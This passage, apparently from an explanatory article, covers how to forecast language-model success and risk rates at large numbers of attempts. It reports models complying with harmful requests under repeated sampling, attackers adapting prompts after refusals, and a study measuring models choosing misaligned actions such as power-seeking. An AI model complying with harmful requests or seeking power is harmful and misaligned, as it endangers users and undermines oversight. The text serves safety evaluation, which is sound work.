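An average error is little help in judging how far to trust a particular forecast, so Tironi and colleagues derive confidence intervals from the fit itself, which requires no further attempts. The more steeply the likelihood falls as α and β move away from their best values, the more precisely the data determine them. The method converts this curvature into standard errors for α and β, uses the sensitivity of pass@k to each parameter to calculate its standard error, and extends the interval 1.96 standard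 errors either side of the forecast.

With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals at k = 60 were 25 to 30 points wide on average, depending on the measure of success. For pass@60, the average was about 25 points. The intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models tested. This check is less demanding than it sounds because the intervals allow for chance in which 30 tasks are on the benchmark, while the reference uses the same 30 tasks. For one model on the 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average width was 2.7 points.

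The difference is roughly what we would expect if the width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. By the same rule, a benchmark of 128 problems would have intervals about 12 points wide for pass@60 from five attempts per problem. More attempts per problem would narrow them somewhat, and a larger k could widen them again. The intervals are also calculated as if the fitted family of distributions were correct, so they leave out any error from a tail with a different shape.

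## How far can such forecasts be trusted for capabilities and risks?

Kazdan and colleagues name reinforcement learning with verified rewards as one use for such forecasts. This training uses a model's own attempts and rewards those that pass an automatic check. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reward, so the developer needs enough attempts to expect at least one success. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. With 100 attempts, the chance of a success is under 10%.

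A developer doesn't know the success rate of each problem in advance, but a pass@k forecast gives the share of training problems that would produce at least one success in k attempts. On the benchmark with α = 0.35 and β = 5, that share is 66% for k = 100 and 85% for k = 1,000, so ten times as much computation would make another 19% of the problems usable. An error of a few percentage points in the forecast would rarely change the developer's decision, and the developer would soon notice it during training.

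Errors about risk can matter more. If a provider has 300 million users who each make one request a day, and one response in a million is harmful, users will receive about 300 harmful responses a day. A test of 10,000 responses would have only a 1% chance of containing a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how misleading it can be to test a single response per request. They gave several models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when they gave only their most likely response. When the models gave 10,000 random responses per request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

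### What a fixed number of attempts can reveal

Suppose a model attempts each problem in a benchmark once and solves 10% of them. Its pass@10 would be about 65% if it had a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, but only 10% if it always solved one problem in ten and never solved the rest. An evaluator cannot distinguish these two cases from single attempts, even by adding more problems.

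A second attempt at each problem would distinguish them, because the model would succeed twice on 1% of the problems in the first case and on 10% in the second. But other pairs of benchmarks would still look alike. As in Tironi and colleagues' tests with five attempts, the counts from n attempts per problem depend only on the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ, which are the first n moments of the difficulty distribution. Pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k. Singh and Singh prove that for every k above n, two distributions can have the same first n moments but different values of pass@k. Adding problems makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise, but doesn't measure the higher ones.

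Even the general form of the curve can be impossible to determine from the samples. Singh and Singh construct a benchmark with a finite set of success rates that gives exactly the same counts in 64 attempts as a benchmark with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failure rate eventually falls exponentially on the first benchmark and as a power law on the second.

How much this matters in practice depends on how far apart the possible values of pass@k are. Singh and Singh calculated the lowest and highest pass@1,000 that would fit the counts from 16 or 64 attempts per problem. They treated the success rates in Brown and colleagues' recorded attempts as the true rates, and assumed that the evaluator knew the exact probability of every count, as if there were infinitely many problems.

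| Benchmark and model | Pass@1,000 from the recorded rates | Possible values given 16 attempts | Possible values given 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to over 99.9% | 96.8–96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| Code Contests, Llama 3 70B | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

With 16 attempts per problem, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape, at least on MATH and Code Contests. With 64, the shape hardly matters in principle. The main comparison in Kazdan's paper uses about 78 attempts per problem on average, but its budgets of 1,000 attempts or fewer allow an average of at most about eight, so dependence on the assumed shape is a stronger objection to forecasts made with those smaller budgets.

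In practice, an evaluator also never knows the exact probabilities of the counts. For 128 MATH problems with 16 attempts each by Llama 3 8B, Singh and Singh give a 95% confidence interval that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape and typically runs from 58% to 100%. It is wider than necessary because it uses only the number of problems with no successes.

They also tested how much error the beta distribution itself introduces, by fitting it to the exact probabilities of the success counts from 64 attempts. They treated a problem with no success in 10,000 attempts as having a success rate of about 1 in 20,000 instead of zero. The forecasts of pass@1,000 on MATH were 91.3% for the 8B model and 95.7% for the 70B model, against reference values of 93.4% and 97.0%. On Code Contests, the forecast was 27.7% against a reference value of 31.9%, though much of that gap depends on how the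 87 of 140 problems with no recorded success are treated.

On GSM8K, the forecast was off by only 0.2 points, but it underestimated the number of unsolved problems by a factor of about 200. Nearly all the remaining failure came from one problem with a success rate of 0.0013, while every other problem had a rate above 0.2. A smooth distribution fitted to the easy problems assigns almost no probability to such an outlier. This forecast would be nearly perfect by the mean squared error used in Kazdan's paper, which is a reasonable measure for predicting the overall score but not the number of problems that remain unsolved.

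The convergence proof by Kazdan and colleagues doesn't resolve this objection, because it only proves convergence to the best-fitting beta distribution. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.01. The beta distribution that best fits these rates has α of about 0.44 and β of about 1.49, and gives a pass@1,000 of 95%. The true value is over 99.99%, and more attempts would not remove the error.

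The case for the method therefore rests on its good results with real data, including SABER's average error of 1.66 points. Singh and Singh accept this kind of evidence and don't reject the beta-binomial model, but they ask evaluators to report its forecasts separately from direct measurements and from the range of values the data allow. Past accuracy is a good reason to trust a forecast on a similar benchmark, but a weaker reason to trust one on a benchmark built to be unusually hard.

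Their theorem assumes the same number of attempts at every problem, so it does not directly cover dynamic sampling. In the earlier example with ten very hard problems, by the end the model has either solved each problem or failed it 82 times, so the evaluator can measure pass@k directly for k up to 82. But a forecast for k = 1,000 still needs an assumption about the ten unsolved problems. Singh and Singh also make the general point that trying hard problems more often cannot by itself determine pass@k for large k.

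Biologists face a similar limit when they predict how many new species another expedition will find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) explains that predictions far beyond the size of the first sample need an extra assumption, such as a power-law tail.

### Impossible problems

A beta distribution implies that pass@k approaches 100%, but if a share π of the problems is impossible, it can only approach 1 − π. Zero inflation adds this share to the model as a third parameter, and the forecast becomes

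pass@k = (1 − π)·[1 − Be(α, β + k) / Be(α, β)].

This has the same form as Levi's curve with a ceiling, but the evaluator now estimates the ceiling from the counts on individual problems.

Impossible problems are difficult to distinguish from very hard ones. A problem with a success rate of 0.0001 has a 37% chance of showing no success in 10,000 attempts, so some of the 87 unsolved Code Contests problems may be solvable. With fewer attempts, the uncertainty is larger. On the benchmark with α = 0.35 and β = 5, about a third of the problems show no success in 100 attempts. If all of those were impossible, pass@10,000 would be about 66%, but under the beta distribution it is 93%. The number of problems with just one or two successes gives some evidence about which is closer to the truth, since a continuous spread of low success rates should produce many such problems.

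Kazdan and colleagues tried a zero-inflated beta distribution with dynamic sampling on MATH, Code Contests and AdvBench. They graph the results in an appendix and keep the plain beta distribution in their main method. In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Verine and colleagues compared related models on three programming benchmarks. They found explicit zero inflation particularly informative in one setting, where many success rates were at or near zero. Zero inflation therefore seems worth trying when many problems remain unsolved, but there is little reason to add the extra parameter everywhere.

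Leaving out impossible problems tends to make forecasts too high at very large k, which for misuse is usually the less dangerous mistake.

### Attempts that learn from failure

Treating attempts as independent seems to be a good approximation when one model receives the same prompt repeatedly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. A problem's success rate varied little more between sessions than it would by chance. They estimated the resulting correlation between attempts at 0.0007, where zero would mean independence.

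Kazdan and colleagues exclude agents that learn from their failures, such as models that reflect on their mistakes, programs that repair code after seeing test results, and attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's responses. If an agent's success rate on a problem starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.001 after every failure, it needs about 76 attempts for a 95% chance of success, instead of the 3,000 it would need at a constant rate. A forecast based on independent attempts would greatly underestimate its chance of success. This is a serious limit for predicting misuse, because a determined attacker has a strong incentive to learn from refusals.

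The success rate also depends on the test procedure, including the prompt, the limit on response length and the scorer. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A forecast for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of what users will encounter.

Small scoring errors also matter more at large k. If a checker wrongly accepts one in 10,000 incorrect answers, and these errors are independent, after 10,000 attempts it will mark as solved about 63% of the problems the model can never solve. A forecast of the measured score could then be accurate but badly overstate what the model can do.

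### Much larger numbers of attempts

With 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates much below 1 in 10,000. They say leading laboratories need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude higher. These laboratories can also collect many more samples, and the researchers suggest fitting a power law might work better for them.

Errors grow as the forecast extends to more attempts. Suppose an evaluator measures the failure rate at n attempts correctly but overestimates α by 0.1. At ten times n, the forecast failure rate is too low by a factor of about 1.3. At a million times n, it is too low by a factor of 4, even if the curve follows a power law over that whole range. Existing tests give no evidence that it does.

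### Many users and different requests

Pass@k describes repeated attempts at the same requests. A provider also wants to know the chance that at least one of n different requests, each made once, will produce a harmful response. If the requests are random and independent draws from ordinary use, this chance is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average success rate. Averaging the success rates before applying the formula is correct here, although it gives the wrong answer for pass@k. On the benchmark with an average rate of 6.5%, at least one of 100 randomly drawn requests would almost certainly succeed, but only 66% of the requests would succeed if each were tried 100 times.

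When harmful responses are rare, p̄ may depend mostly on a few dangerous requests that a small test set misses. Making the test resemble ordinary use does not remove this problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses precision when events are rare enough.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to forecast how dangerous the worst request in a large deployment will be. For each request in a test set, they measure the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score,

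ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. In the upper tail, they assume that the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that one request in n should exceed.

Converting the line back to probabilities makes −log p a power of n. Brown and colleagues' law has the same form, but it uses repeated attempts instead of different requests and pass@k instead of the highest probability. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so it should halve again with each further factor of ten. The method would forecast a highest probability of 1% among 10,000 requests and 10% among 100,000.

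Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

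These errors are hardly comparable with SABER's, although they look much worse. An average error of 1.66 percentage points is excellent for an attack success rate of 80%, but too large to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand. In a second test, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that developers give a model and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Many of these probabilities were larger, and the average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

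Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, and they did not study changes in the kinds of request that users make. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the method needs a straight tail and a test set that includes the kinds of request with the highest risk. If one request in 100 million is dangerous, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to that test set would then describe the ordinary requests rather than the dangerous ones.

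Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. Forecasters therefore can't rely on the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found as a safety margin.

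Measuring individual requests more accurately would help with part of this problem. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each response. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful responses. But the technique requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack, and the evaluator still has to choose which requests to test.
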